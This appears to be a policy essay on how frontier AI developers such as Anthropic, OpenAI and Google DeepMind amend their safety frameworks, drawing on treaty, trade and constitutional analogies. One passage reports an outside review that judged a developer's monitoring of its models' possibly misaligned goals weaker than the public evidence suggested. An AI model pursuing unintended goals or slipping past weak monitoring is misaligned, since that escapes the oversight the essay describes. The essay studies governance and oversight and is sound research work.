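American federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, accept public comments and explain the final version. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal AI law for leaving this process out. Khan argues that consultation makes it harder for regulated companies to control how the rules that apply to them are revised, and gives those companies a predictable process to plan around.

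Consultation alone will do less when a developer revises its own framework than when a government agency writes a rule, because the developer controls the process from the start. Agencies take serious objections into account partly because a court can strike down a rule that ignores them, whereas a voluntary promise rarely gives anyone the right to sue. The amendment rule should therefore require the company to publish the main objections and its answers before the board votes. It should also restart the notice period if the company weakens the draft partway through, since people will otherwise have commented on an outdated version.

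American agencies must normally publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but they can skip this wait when the rule relieves a restriction. The exception makes sense if the wait is only meant to let regulated companies prepare. It would be harmful in a safety framework, because when a developer frees itself from a restriction, outsiders are the ones who need the time.

Several countries delay constitutional amendments until after an election. Sweden's parliament must normally pass the same text twice, with a general election in between. Finland's parliament also votes before and after an election, and the second vote requires a two-thirds majority. It can skip the wait if five-sixths of those voting declare the amendment urgent.

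The election lets voters replace the politicians who proposed the change. Outsiders can't replace an AI company's directors, so the same people would usually vote again after 60 days. If all seven considered the change afresh, the harmful change that passes a five-vote rule 42 percent of the time would pass both votes only 18 percent of the time, while the sound change's chance of passing would fall only from 97 to 95 percent. But most directors will repeat their first vote unless they have learned something new, so a second vote is worth adding mainly if the company must first collect objections and an outside review.

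Finland's urgency procedure, which requires a five-sixths majority, is worth adapting for cases in which keeping the old text would be dangerous. On a seven-member board, that majority is six votes. If an ordinary change needs five, six directors could approve an urgent one immediately and publish their reasons the same day. The rule should bar them from using this procedure for a change that would let the company release a model.

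### Anthropic's 2026 revisions under a 60-day rule

Anthropic amended version 3.0 of its policy four times, after gaps of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. If it had published each version on the same date but with 60 days' notice, every amendment would have been published before the previous version took effect. Three versions would have been pending at once in the last days of May.

| Version and publication date | Effective date with 60 days' notice | Changes that should have waited | Changes that should have been exempt |
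|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1, April 2 | June 1 | New wording of the research-automation threshold | Statement that Anthropic may pause when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2, April 29 | June 28 | None | The whole revision, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews |
| 3.3, May 26 | July 25 | New threshold for novel weapons; rules for reporting on individual models | Terminology |
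| 3.4, July 8 | September 6 | Research-automation threshold again; fewer staff to see unredacted Risk Reports; earlier cut-off date for the reports | Promise to disclose redactions; typo corrections |

Only the April 29 revision should have been entirely exempt from the notice period, because it removed no protections. Versions 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4 combined changes that deserved notice with changes that didn't. The notice period should therefore apply to each change separately, so a company can adopt the harmless ones immediately.

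A drafter can prevent the pile-up by letting the company propose loosenings only on fixed dates, such as once a quarter. Each 60-day period would then end about a month before the next began, and the company would have a reason to word its proposals carefully.

A notice period might have helped Anthropic, because an outside reader of the April draft might have raised the question about steady or slowing progress that led the company to reword its research-automation threshold again 97 days later.

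The reduction in staff access shows a drawback of notice periods. Anthropic wanted fewer employees to see the unredacted reports because some information in them was highly sensitive. If the change had required a 60-day wait, the old rule would still have applied to the August Risk Report, and the company would have had to share that information with all regularly cleared staff, delay the report, or use an urgent procedure.

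### What the law requires after a change

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of Senate Bill 53, gives developers 30 days after a material change to publish and justify it. A developer could therefore loosen a commitment on June 1, release a model under the new wording on June 9 and publish the change on July 1. It would have to publish a transparency report by the release date, including a summary of its risk assessments and other steps under the framework, so an attentive reader might notice signs of the change earlier. Zhu points out that the law doesn't define "material modification".

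California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The ban could deter a company from presenting a weaker framework as an improvement, but a company that openly weakens its framework and explains why has met its duty.

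Under the law, a framework must also describe how the developer will revisit and update it, and the developer must comply with its framework. So if a company says in its framework that it will give 60 days' notice before loosening a commitment, skipping the notice would presumably be unlawful.

In Europe, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. According to Zhu, they must give each update to the European Union's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that combines the European and Californian duties, the five days start when the company confirms the update, and the company sends an unredacted copy. The AI Office can thus learn more than the public, and sooner than California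 requires, but only after the company has decided to make the change.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 required developers to review their safety protocols every year and republish them after a material modification. Later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law. IAPP's *A view from DC* groups the two as transparency laws and identifies independent audits as the main difference in Illinois's Senate Bill 315. These revision duties apply when a developer changes its protocol or afterward, and none of them lets a regulator block the change.

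Congress could still override the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that a year of federal efforts had produced an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, but no statute. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, went to a House committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

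The July summary *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) also describes a federal power to restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. That power applies to the model, not to the company's decision to amend its framework.

Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws before federal standards and testing methods exist, there could be a period in which neither system works. A drafter should therefore write the duties to give notice and publish changes into the framework in full, because a promise to "comply with applicable law" would require less whenever the law required less.

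### Explaining a change and listing every change

Readers need to know what changed in a framework as well as why. A company can give good reasons for a new approach to security without mentioning every promise it dropped, and readers can't fully identify most material changes from developers' own accounts. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic moved its security-audit commitments into a separate compliance document, and Zhu found no mention of the move in the company's long explanation of the rewrite.

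Zhu proposes a duty to enumerate, which would require a developer to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers could check the list against the text. Some evidence suggests that a list helps more than a longer explanation. Across eight revisions, the share of changes that readers could not fully identify tended to be lower when the developer published more separate items (rank correlation −0.58). The correlation with the length of the account was weaker (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few for precise estimates.

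Zhu seems too generous in saying that a marked-up copy would automatically satisfy the duty. The marked-up copy of Anthropic's April 2 revision contains 15 blocks of edits. Six are editorial, and the other nine make up the five material changes. Readers can see every edit but have to work out which ones matter, and Anthropic published nothing that gives the direction of two of the material changes. A marked-up copy also can't show that a deleted promise has moved to another document.

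A better rule would require both a marked-up copy and a table of material changes. For each change, the table would give the old and new wording, say whether the change tightens or loosens the commitment, explain why it was made, and name the new document if the commitment had moved. METR's template already pairs a changelog with a line-by-line comparison. The company would still decide which changes were material and could label a loosening a clarification, so someone else should check the table before the board votes.

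### When the law applies to a different document

Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements such as California's. It issued the first version on December 19, 2025, and the fourth on July 24, 2026. In the framework, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with justifications within 30 days of a material update, in wording very close to California's. But when Zhu collected the documents, the three earlier versions were no longer on the framework's website, so readers couldn't check Anthropic's description of the changes.

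Anthropic updates the two documents at different times. It revised its novel-weapons threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy on May 26 and in the compliance framework on June 8. Its July change to the research-automation threshold took 16 days to reach the compliance framework, and the April change apparently took 67. During these gaps, the company's voluntary policy and its legal document defined the danger differently.

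Anthropic's remaining promises to delay a model are in an appendix to the voluntary policy. Unless the compliance framework repeats them, California probably can't penalise the company for breaking them or demand a justification when it removes them. The ban on misleading statements would still help a little, because it isn't limited to statements about the compliance framework. Conversely, the amendment clause in the voluntary policy doesn't protect the compliance framework.

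The simplest remedy is to repeat each red line word for word in both documents and state that the stricter text applies if they differ. Changes to either document should go through the same procedure, and the company should keep every past version online.

Companies can reasonably object that if breaking a promise can lead to a fine, their lawyers will want to narrow the promise, and that a voluntary document may be the only place for an ambitious one. A drafter could therefore put short, clear prohibitions in both documents and leave broader goals in the voluntary one.

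### Outside review before the board votes

An outside reviewer could check the company's list of changes and test its reasons for them during the notice period. Developers use outside reviewers, but for other purposes. Anthropic, for example, uses them for its Risk Reports and yearly compliance check.

Lawmakers, too, have mostly considered compliance audits. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of Senate Bill 53 would have required yearly audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted section contains no such requirement. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its current framework does not assess whether past changes weakened that framework.

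Anthropic's rules for choosing Risk Report reviewers are a good model. Reviewers need relevant expertise and reasons to be candid, and they can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The company chooses them with the trustees' approval. For amendments, the trustees should choose the reviewers themselves, because management is proposing the change under review. The company would have to pay, but it could agree several years' fees in advance so that a reviewer wouldn't lose its next contract over an unfavourable opinion.

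Suitable reviewers may be hard to find. Anthropic describes its outside review as an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. Khan suggests that government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five leading developers. Khan is discussing assessments of models, but a public body that already did those would also be well placed to review amendments.

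The reviewer should receive the same evidence as the directors, including test results and cost estimates. The reviewer also needs a list of forthcoming models that the old wording might restrict, since a company is unlikely to publish one voluntarily. Anthropic's Risk Report reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and the same rule would work here.

METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's Risk Report shows what a reviewer can learn from such access. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Examples withheld from the public version also led METR to believe the company's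 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR could therefore correct the public's impression of the evidence and explain which part of the argument supported the conclusion, but it could not establish that the models were safe. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A reviewer could usually tell whether an amendment loosens a commitment just by comparing the two texts. It could also check whether a company's tests had the flaws the company described. But it would struggle to verify a claim that rivals lack safeguards, because the company proposing the amendment can't give it access to those rivals' private evidence. It also couldn't settle whether a new danger threshold was in the right place if the underlying science was still uncertain.

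An outside review must finish before the vote to have much influence. Anthropic's outside reviewers may receive a Risk Report after the board and trustees do, though the company hopes eventually to complete the outside review first. In a 60-day notice period, the reviewer could have the first 30 days to publish an opinion, and the company and the public could have the remaining 30 to respond.

It is harder to decide whether the reviewer should have a veto. With a veto, a mistaken reviewer could keep a bad rule in force, and the company would have a strong reason to look for a lenient reviewer. If the opinion is only advice, directors can ignore it. As a compromise, an unfavourable opinion could double the notice period and raise the required vote from five directors to six. The directors could still go ahead, but only after publishing a reply. This suits an answer like METR's, which was a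 best guess and so a good reason to take more time over a change, though a weak one for forbidding it.

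## Making tightening easy and loosening hard

Extra votes, notice periods and outside review slow every change they apply to, including one that would add a safeguard. An asymmetric amendment rule avoids this by making loosening harder than tightening. For example, four directors on the board of seven could tighten a top-tier commitment immediately, while loosening it would take five votes, 60 days' notice and an outside opinion.

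The main reason to treat tightening and loosening differently is that commercial pressure mostly favours loosening, and three-quarters of past changes to existing commitments loosened them. A stricter commitment delays the developer or costs it money, so its managers already have a reason to examine the proposal carefully. A mistaken loosening may harm people outside the company, who had no vote on it, whereas a mistaken tightening usually causes a delay that the company can recover from.

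Developers also sometimes face pressure to be more cautious. Eadicicco reported Anthropic's November pause on releasing new advanced models, and Amodei announced other voluntary steps the same day. None of these steps needed an amendment, because a policy that sets minimum safeguards leaves a company free to do more. Making such a step a lasting commitment is slower, because only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose one. An asymmetric rule could let directors or trustees propose a tightening too, and let the officer impose a temporary one until the board meets.

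If four directors can adopt a commitment that takes five to remove, a bare majority that expects to lose a seat can bind its successors. The drafter can prevent this by letting four votes bring a commitment into force but requiring five votes to remove it only if five directors voted for it.

### The Paris Agreement

Countries that join the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* submit national climate plans, called nationally determined contributions. Under Article 4.3, each new plan "will represent a progression" beyond the current one. Article 4.11 lets a country adjust its existing plan at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Neither article specifies a consequence for lowering a target.

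The question became urgent in 2017, when the Trump administration considered weakening the American pledge to cut emissions by 26 to 28 percent. According to 6 Pump Court's *Can ambition run backwards*, a post by a barristers' chambers, negotiators had assumed that pledges could only go up, which they called "no backsliding". C2ES's *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017), a brief from an American climate policy organisation, argued instead that Article 4.11 encourages upward adjustments without forbidding downward ones, and reported that negotiators had discussed an explicit ban and rejected it. Church, in *Can the US legally weaken its Paris Agreement climate pledge*, observed that this permissive reading seemed to be prevailing. On June 1 the administration announced that it would leave the agreement altogether, which, as Werksman notes, it did on executive authority alone.

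Mexico and Brazil loosened their pledges less obviously, by keeping their percentage targets but raising the baselines from which they measured the cuts. Greenpeace sued in Mexico, arguing that the new plan would allow another 14 million tons of emissions, according to InforMEA, a portal on environmental treaties. Climate Action Tracker (2022), which assesses national pledges, reports that Greenpeace won and that the revised target lost its force in October 2021. The court's order also suspended Mexico's commitments on adapting to climate change, Dialogue Earth reported, although the lawsuit was about emissions.

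In Brazil, young activists said the same manoeuvre would allow 400 million more tonnes by 2030. But in May 2021 a court found the plan was not less ambitious, because it included a carbon-neutrality element, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Six Youths v. Minister of Environment and Others*. In effect, the court let a promise in one part of the plan make up for a weakening in another.

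The International Court of Justice has since read the agreement more strictly. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, it said that successive plans must become "more demanding over time" (Euronews, 2025). The legal scholar Rajamani cautions that each country's freedom to set its own plan still dominates, which may limit the opinion's practical effect. A decade of argument could have been shorter if the text had expressly banned weaker plans and named someone to compare each new plan with the old one, but the negotiating history shows that some countries would not have accepted that.

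### Ozone, trade and environmental law

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a fast procedure for changing the limits on chemicals it already covers. Under Article 2(9), members first seek consensus. If they can't reach it, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change binds every member six months after official notice, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Any country may also adopt stricter limits on its own.

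The text does not reserve the fast procedure for tightening, but members have mostly used it that way. In 1992, they moved developed countries' deadline for ending CFC production from 2000 to 1996. When American farmers wanted to keep using the pesticide methyl bromide after its 2005 deadline, the members kept the deadline but approved exemptions for critical uses. This was a much smaller retreat than a new deadline, because other countries had to approve the exemptions each year. The exemptions for 2005 came to more than a third of American consumption in 1991, and they shrank over the following decade.

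Trade agreements distinguish a standstill from a ratchet. Suppose a country caps foreign ownership of its airlines at 49 percent when it signs an agreement, and later raises the cap to 70 percent. Under a standstill clause, the country can lower the cap to 49 percent again. Under a ratchet clause, like the one in the investment chapter of the North American Free Trade Agreement, it must keep the cap at 70 percent or higher. An AI developer should apply a ratchet only to commitments it has formally adopted. If every voluntary improvement became permanent, engineers would have a reason not to try stronger safeguards.

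Some trade rules let a country withdraw a commitment if it compensates the countries affected. After losing a dispute with Antigua over online gambling, the United States moved in 2007 to withdraw its commitment on gambling services. It reached settlements with the European Union, Japan and Canada by opening other sectors, such as warehousing. This works because the affected countries can judge whether the compensation is adequate. But the people a red line protects cannot negotiate with the developer, so nobody can accept compensation on their behalf.

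In environmental law, non-regression is the principle that protection should not decline. France wrote it into its environmental code in 2016, in a law that also banned neonicotinoid pesticides. Four years later, parliament allowed temporary exemptions from the ban for sugar beet. The principle could not prevent this because it was in an ordinary statute, which parliament could override with another. A developer's rule that makes loosening harder than tightening has the same weakness if the board can repeal it by an ordinary vote.

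### Changes that are hard to classify

A rule that makes loosening harder than tightening gives a company a reason to describe every loosening as something else. On its website, Anthropic called its May 2025 change to the insider-threat standard "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The rule therefore needs to define loosening in a way that does not depend on what the company calls a change.

A change is a tightening only if everything the new text allows the company to do or leave undone was already allowed under the old text. If the new text allows anything the old text did not, the change is a loosening, even if it also adds restrictions.

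This definition also settles how to treat mixed changes, which tighten a commitment in one way and loosen it in another. More than one in six of the material changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced were mixed. Under Meta's old framework, for example, the instruction for a high-risk model was "Do not release". The 2026 framework allows the company to deploy such a model after mitigation, but requires strong additional evidence that the mitigations can withstand attack. The change is a loosening because P′ now includes deploying the model. If the parts of a mixed change can be separated, the company should be able to adopt the stricter one immediately.

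Replacing one measure with a supposed equivalent is harder to judge. Anthropic's old policy required a full assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" (a measure of training scale) of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements. Version 3.0 replaced this with Risk Reports every three to six months. The schedule is at least as strict as before, but the numerical trigger is gone. The current policy still calls for a separate analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model, but the company decides what "significantly" means. A developer that claims equivalence should have to show that the new measure covers every case the old one did.

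A company can also loosen a commitment by redefining the threshold that triggers it, without changing the promise itself. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision changed its research-acceleration threshold from covering a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to covering only one that "has been used" to do so. A model that could accelerate development but hasn't yet been used that way would cross the old threshold but not the new one. The revision also dropped "e.g. 2x" from the threshold, though the company could reply that this was only an example.

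When the old wording is ambiguous, the fair comparison is between the new text and the strictest reasonable reading of the old one. Otherwise a developer could write vaguely, take credit for the strict reading and later adopt the lenient one. For example, readers could take the February 2026 research-automation threshold to mean a doubling in researchers' productivity until Anthropic ruled that out in April. The remaining reading, a doubling in progress, is probably harder to meet, because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress.

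Moving a duty to another document can weaken it. Anthropic's old policy called for plans that included independent checks of its threat modelling, audits of sampled controls, and periodic testing by renowned outside experts. In the compliance framework that replaced this passage, Zhu found only a statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Even moving a duty word for word loosens it if the new document is easier to amend.

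Written rules make these judgments fairly consistent. When two Claude models re-coded Zhu's sample, their codes for what had happened to each commitment closely matched the final codes, with an agreement score of 0.92. Unlike the models, however, a company's own staff would have a stake in the answer.

### A procedure for sorting changes

A workable procedure might run as follows:

1. The company lists each change separately, with the old and new wording side by side.
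2. A reviewer chosen by the trustees decides whether the new text permits anything that the strictest reasonable reading of the old text did not.
3. If the reviewer is unsure, the change counts as a loosening.
4. A tightening elsewhere cannot offset a loosening. Each change takes its own route, and the board can overrule the reviewer only by the vote that loosening requires.

The table applies this to parts of Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision and to the five changes in Anthropic's July 2026 one.

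| Change | What the new text permits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind drops "can" and "e.g. 2x" from a threshold | Waiting until someone has used the model to accelerate research | Loosening |
| Google DeepMind "may" update a safety case, instead of "will" | Leaving the case as it is after further testing | Loosening |
| Google DeepMind replaces three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" | Sending decisions to a different body | Loosening |
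| Google DeepMind may weigh a model's risk against competitors' models | Deploying partly because rivals' models are also dangerous | Loosening, although the text is new |
| Anthropic excludes steady or slowing progress from its research-automation threshold | Staying below the threshold while AI masks a slowdown from other causes | Loosening |
| Anthropic shows unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Withholding the full report from most staff | Loosening |
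| Anthropic's Risk Reports may stop up to 30 days before publication | Omitting the latest models and activities | Loosening |
| Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Nothing new | Tightening |
| Anthropic may divide a report among several outside reviewers | A review in which no single outsider reads everything | Doubtful, so loosening |

Zhu counted 32 material changes across the Google DeepMind revision, and 17 of them weakened a commitment. The other 15 could probably have taken effect immediately, though the reviewer would need to check that none of the additions created a new permission.

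A change can be a loosening and still be right. Four of Anthropic's five changes are loosenings, which looks severe because the company had a sensible reason for most of them. Restricting access to the full reports may well improve security, and the directors could approve it under the urgent procedure because it would not let the company release a model. The 30-day cut-off is a detail that belongs in a lower tier, where the harder procedure would not apply.

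### "Equally or more robust"

One promise in Anthropic's policy already works somewhat like an asymmetric rule. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", but warns that the specifics may change. Engineers can therefore replace a filter without asking the board, as long as the new one is at least as good.

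Anthropic's policy is unclear about what standard the new measures must meet. It requires filters at least as robust as the company's "initial Constitutional Classifiers", which sets a fixed floor, like a standstill. The phrase "over time" could also mean that each improvement becomes the new floor, like a ratchet. If later filters stop far more attacks than the first ones did, the standstill reading lets Anthropic give up the entire gain.

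The security part is vaguer, because it refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls". Robustness also depends on the attackers, so an unchanged filter may protect less each year. The promise is also in doubt because a footnote describes its column as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, not a source of additional ones.

A firmer version might read: "We will not replace a listed safeguard unless an outside tester finds that the replacement stops at least as many current attacks." This gives engineers the same freedom and adds a test that an outsider can run. This sentence would also need top-tier protection.

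### Whether developers would promise less

The main objection to an asymmetric rule is that developers who cannot easily retreat will promise less, or put off tightening until they are certain. According to C2ES, some Paris Agreement negotiators likewise feared that a ban on downward revisions would produce weaker initial pledges, and some thought countries would stay in the agreement longer if they could adjust their targets.

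Tariffs provide some evidence for the first fear. Members of the World Trade Organization promise not to raise tariffs above certain ceilings, and a member that wants a higher ceiling must normally negotiate compensation. Many developing countries have set ceilings far above the tariffs they charge. India's average ceiling is about 50 percent, roughly three times its average tariff. Governments may have other reasons for high ceilings, such as keeping something to bargain with, but room to raise tariffs later is clearly one of them. Even a high ceiling, though, protects exporters against the largest increases.

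The evidence on withdrawal is mixed. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was on course to miss its binding target. But the United States announced that it would leave the Paris Agreement only weeks after the C2ES brief argued that the country could legally lower its pledge and stay. Being allowed to lower a pledge does not keep a member that wants to leave for other reasons. There is no direct evidence from AI developers, because none of their published amendment rules makes loosening harder than tightening.

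The harder the rule makes it to withdraw a commitment, the more it should deter the board from making new ones. Under a five-vote rule, the board of seven independent directors would almost always pass a sound change such as removing a mistaken commitment. With 60 days' notice, the mistake would probably last a few months. Under unanimity, an attempt to remove it would fail about half the time, and a cautious board would be right to hesitate before promising anything. This is another reason to prefer five votes.

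Trial commitments can reduce the deterrent further. A developer could adopt a new promise under the ordinary rules for a year, publish how well it worked, and then vote on whether to protect it. A company that is unsure about a promise could also give it an expiry date. To stop a company from keeping everything on trial, the rule could allow only one extension.

A goal that a developer has already met is a good candidate for protection. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic met its goal of matching the outsiders it pays through its bug bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. Promising to maintain that standard would be much less risky than promising to reach it was in February, when the company had only "moderate confidence" of success.

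## Expiry dates, scheduled reviews and escape clauses

A commitment can also stop binding a developer under its own terms. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, and an escape clause releases the developer when stated conditions arise. Both can reassure a developer that is afraid of promising too much, but a badly drafted clause can undo the protection of a five-vote rule.

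### What expires if nobody acts

Suppose a company promises not to deploy models that could help people make biological weapons until an outside tester has cleared its filters. Two years later, one of the seven board seats is vacant and the other directors are split three to three, so no motion passes. Whether the promise survives the deadlock depends on which provisions the drafter set to expire.

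| What expires | Result of the deadlock | Who has to win a vote | Whom this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commitment | The promise ends | Directors who want to keep it | Executives who want to deploy |
| The extra protection | The promise stays, but four votes can now remove it | Directors who want to drop the promise or restore its protection | Whoever has an ordinary majority |
| Any loosening | An exception adopted a year earlier ends, and the original promise applies again | Directors who want to keep the exception | The people the promise protects |

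If a commitment expires by default, a supermajority rule can weaken it instead of protecting it. When seven independent directors each favour dropping a useful promise with probability 0.6, a rule requiring five votes to drop it lets them do so 42 percent of the time. If the promise instead expires unless four directors renew it, it ends 71 percent of the time, or 90 percent if renewal takes five votes. Management may also be able to end a commitment without persuading the directors. If renewal counted as a policy change at Anthropic, the two officials who can propose such changes could end a commitment by not proposing its renewal.

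Letting only the extra protection expire better addresses the worry that today's directors will bind later ones to a mistake. Some companies put an end date on founders' special voting shares for a similar reason. Temporary extra protection suits a new red line whose wording is untested.

Letting a loosened rule expire works best when the reason for loosening it is temporary, such as a rival's conduct. It is a nuisance when the change corrects a plain error, because the board has to keep approving a fix that nobody disputes. Expiry also can't undo what the company did while the looser rule applied. The clause should specify whether the company must withdraw a model it released under the exception, and it shouldn't allow the company to publish model weights, since nobody can recall those.

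### What happens when laws come up for renewal

Legislatures have used sunset clauses for decades, and renewal often becomes routine. Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, days after the Birmingham pub bombings. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until permanent legislation replaced it in 2000. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent.

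A deadline also doesn't guarantee that anyone will update the text. The Voting Rights Act required some states and counties to get federal approval before changing their election rules. Congress renewed this requirement in 1982 and 2006 without updating the formula for choosing those places, which it had last revised in 1975. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck the formula down, largely because it relied on decades-old data.

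Some laws do lapse. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. Its supporters needed both houses and the president to renew it, while its opponents only had to prevent a vote.

Deadlines also give people something to bargain with. In Texas, many state agencies close unless the legislature renews them. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up a bill that would have kept several agencies open, including the one that licenses doctors, to force a special session on unrelated priorities. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argues in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that expiring tax provisions let politicians extract contributions from the groups that want them renewed.

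An AI company's board could bargain in the same way, with executives agreeing to renew a red line in return for support on a product launch. A drafter can reduce this risk by requiring a separate vote several months before the deadline and keeping the old text in force until that vote is held. These examples don't show how often each problem occurs, but they give little reason to make a top-tier commitment expire by default.

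### Scheduled reviews

A scheduled review makes people reconsider a rule, but the rule stays in force unless they change it. Fourteen American states ask voters at set intervals, usually every 10 or 20 years, whether to hold a constitutional convention. From 1985 to 2024, no state called a convention this way. Voters may have been satisfied with their constitutions or distrusted a process whose results they couldn't predict.

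Florida also has a commission that meets every 20 years and can put amendments directly on the ballot. Voters rejected all eight of its proposals in 1978, but approved eight of nine in 1998 and all seven that reached the ballot in 2018. Giving reviewers the power to force a vote seems to matter more than scheduling a review. But the 2018 commission combined a ban on offshore drilling with a ban on indoor vaping in one amendment, so a developer's rule should require a separate vote on each proposal.

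Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a review, at least once a year, of whether the framework is suitable and whether the company has followed it. The company "may" then update the text. Google DeepMind has issued new versions every seven to nine months, according to the dates on its *Frontier safety* page, so the yearly deadline probably doesn't make revision more frequent. Publishing the findings on compliance would be more useful than another rewrite. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the company must draft a remediation plan if it finds in its yearly assessment that it hasn't followed the European code.

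Scheduled reviews can also come too late when models improve quickly. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tied a revision to an event instead, saying it expected to update the document before any model reached a Critical threshold. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. The trigger was sensible, but OpenAI had stated only an expectation, with no penalty for missing it. A firmer clause would bar further development of any model forecast to reach the threshold until the board had completed the review.

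### Emergency exceptions

An emergency exception suspends a commitment for a limited time without changing its text. The "extreme emergency" clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy was narrow. Williams and Freund record that its example was a reckless developer that AI itself could help stop.

The person who declares an emergency shouldn't be able to extend it alone. American presidents can declare national emergencies and renew them each year, and they have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. In South Africa, a state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60 percent. Bruce Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) proposes a steeper version, with the required vote rising to 80 percent.

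A seven-member board could adapt this by requiring four votes to suspend a commitment for 14 days, five for the next 60 days and six for a final 60. With the probabilities used above, a harmful proposal to suspend would pass the first vote 71 percent of the time. If the directors never changed their minds, it would reach the last stage 16 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a justified proposal. But two weeks is long enough to release a dangerous model, so the suspension should allow only the actions needed to meet the emergency.

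On the day of the vote, the company should publish the commitment it has suspended, its reasons, how each director voted and the date the suspension ends. If some evidence is too sensitive to publish, the company should give it in full to the trustees and a government agency. The company should also have to report afterwards on what it did during the suspension, because a short emergency may be over before outsiders can examine it.

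### Why a costly exit can make a promise last

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain why governments that want a durable agreement may include an escape clause. Governments can't predict when an industry at home will demand protection from imports. With no legal exit, a government under enough pressure will break the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. An escape clause lets the government depart from the agreement temporarily and then return to it. This works only if using the clause carries a penalty.

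A simplified version of the argument uses three quantities: g is what a government gains this year by departing from its promise, V is the value of the future cooperation it loses by breaking the agreement, and k is what it loses by using the escape clause. Suppose V is 6, and g is 1 in most years but 10 in one year out of ten.

Without an escape clause, the government breaks the agreement in the first bad year, which has a 41 percent chance of arriving within five years. If the clause costs 3 to use, the government uses it only in bad years, and the agreement survives. If it costs 0.5, the government uses it every year and the promise is worthless. If it costs 8, the government does better by breaking the agreement, so the clause makes no difference. The cost therefore has to be higher than the gain from breaking the promise in an ordinary year but lower than the value of staying in the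 agreement.

World Trade Organization rules make an escape clause burdensome to use. A government that wants to restrict a surge of imports must investigate, publish a report and show serious injury to a domestic industry. The restriction can last up to four years at first and eight in total, and the exporting countries can eventually retaliate. The United States used this procedure to impose steel tariffs in March 2002. The WTO ruled against them, the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports, and President Bush lifted the tariffs in December 2003.

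There is some evidence that flexibility encourages stronger promises. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, found that countries able to use anti-dumping duties, another legal way to restrict imports, accepted tighter limits on their tariffs. But countries choose whether to set up a system for anti-dumping cases, so it is hard to tell whether the flexibility caused them to accept tighter limits.

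The theory applies only partly to AI. A developer faces similar swings in temptation, since a rival's launch can suddenly make a promise harder to keep. But trading partners can retaliate when a country leaves an agreement, whereas the people a red line protects usually can't. A tariff is also easy to remove later, while the harm from a single deployment may be permanent. An AI escape clause therefore needs a stricter limit on what the company may do after invoking it.

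### What the competitor clauses require

OpenAI's clause is the closest to the trade model. It applies when another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim.

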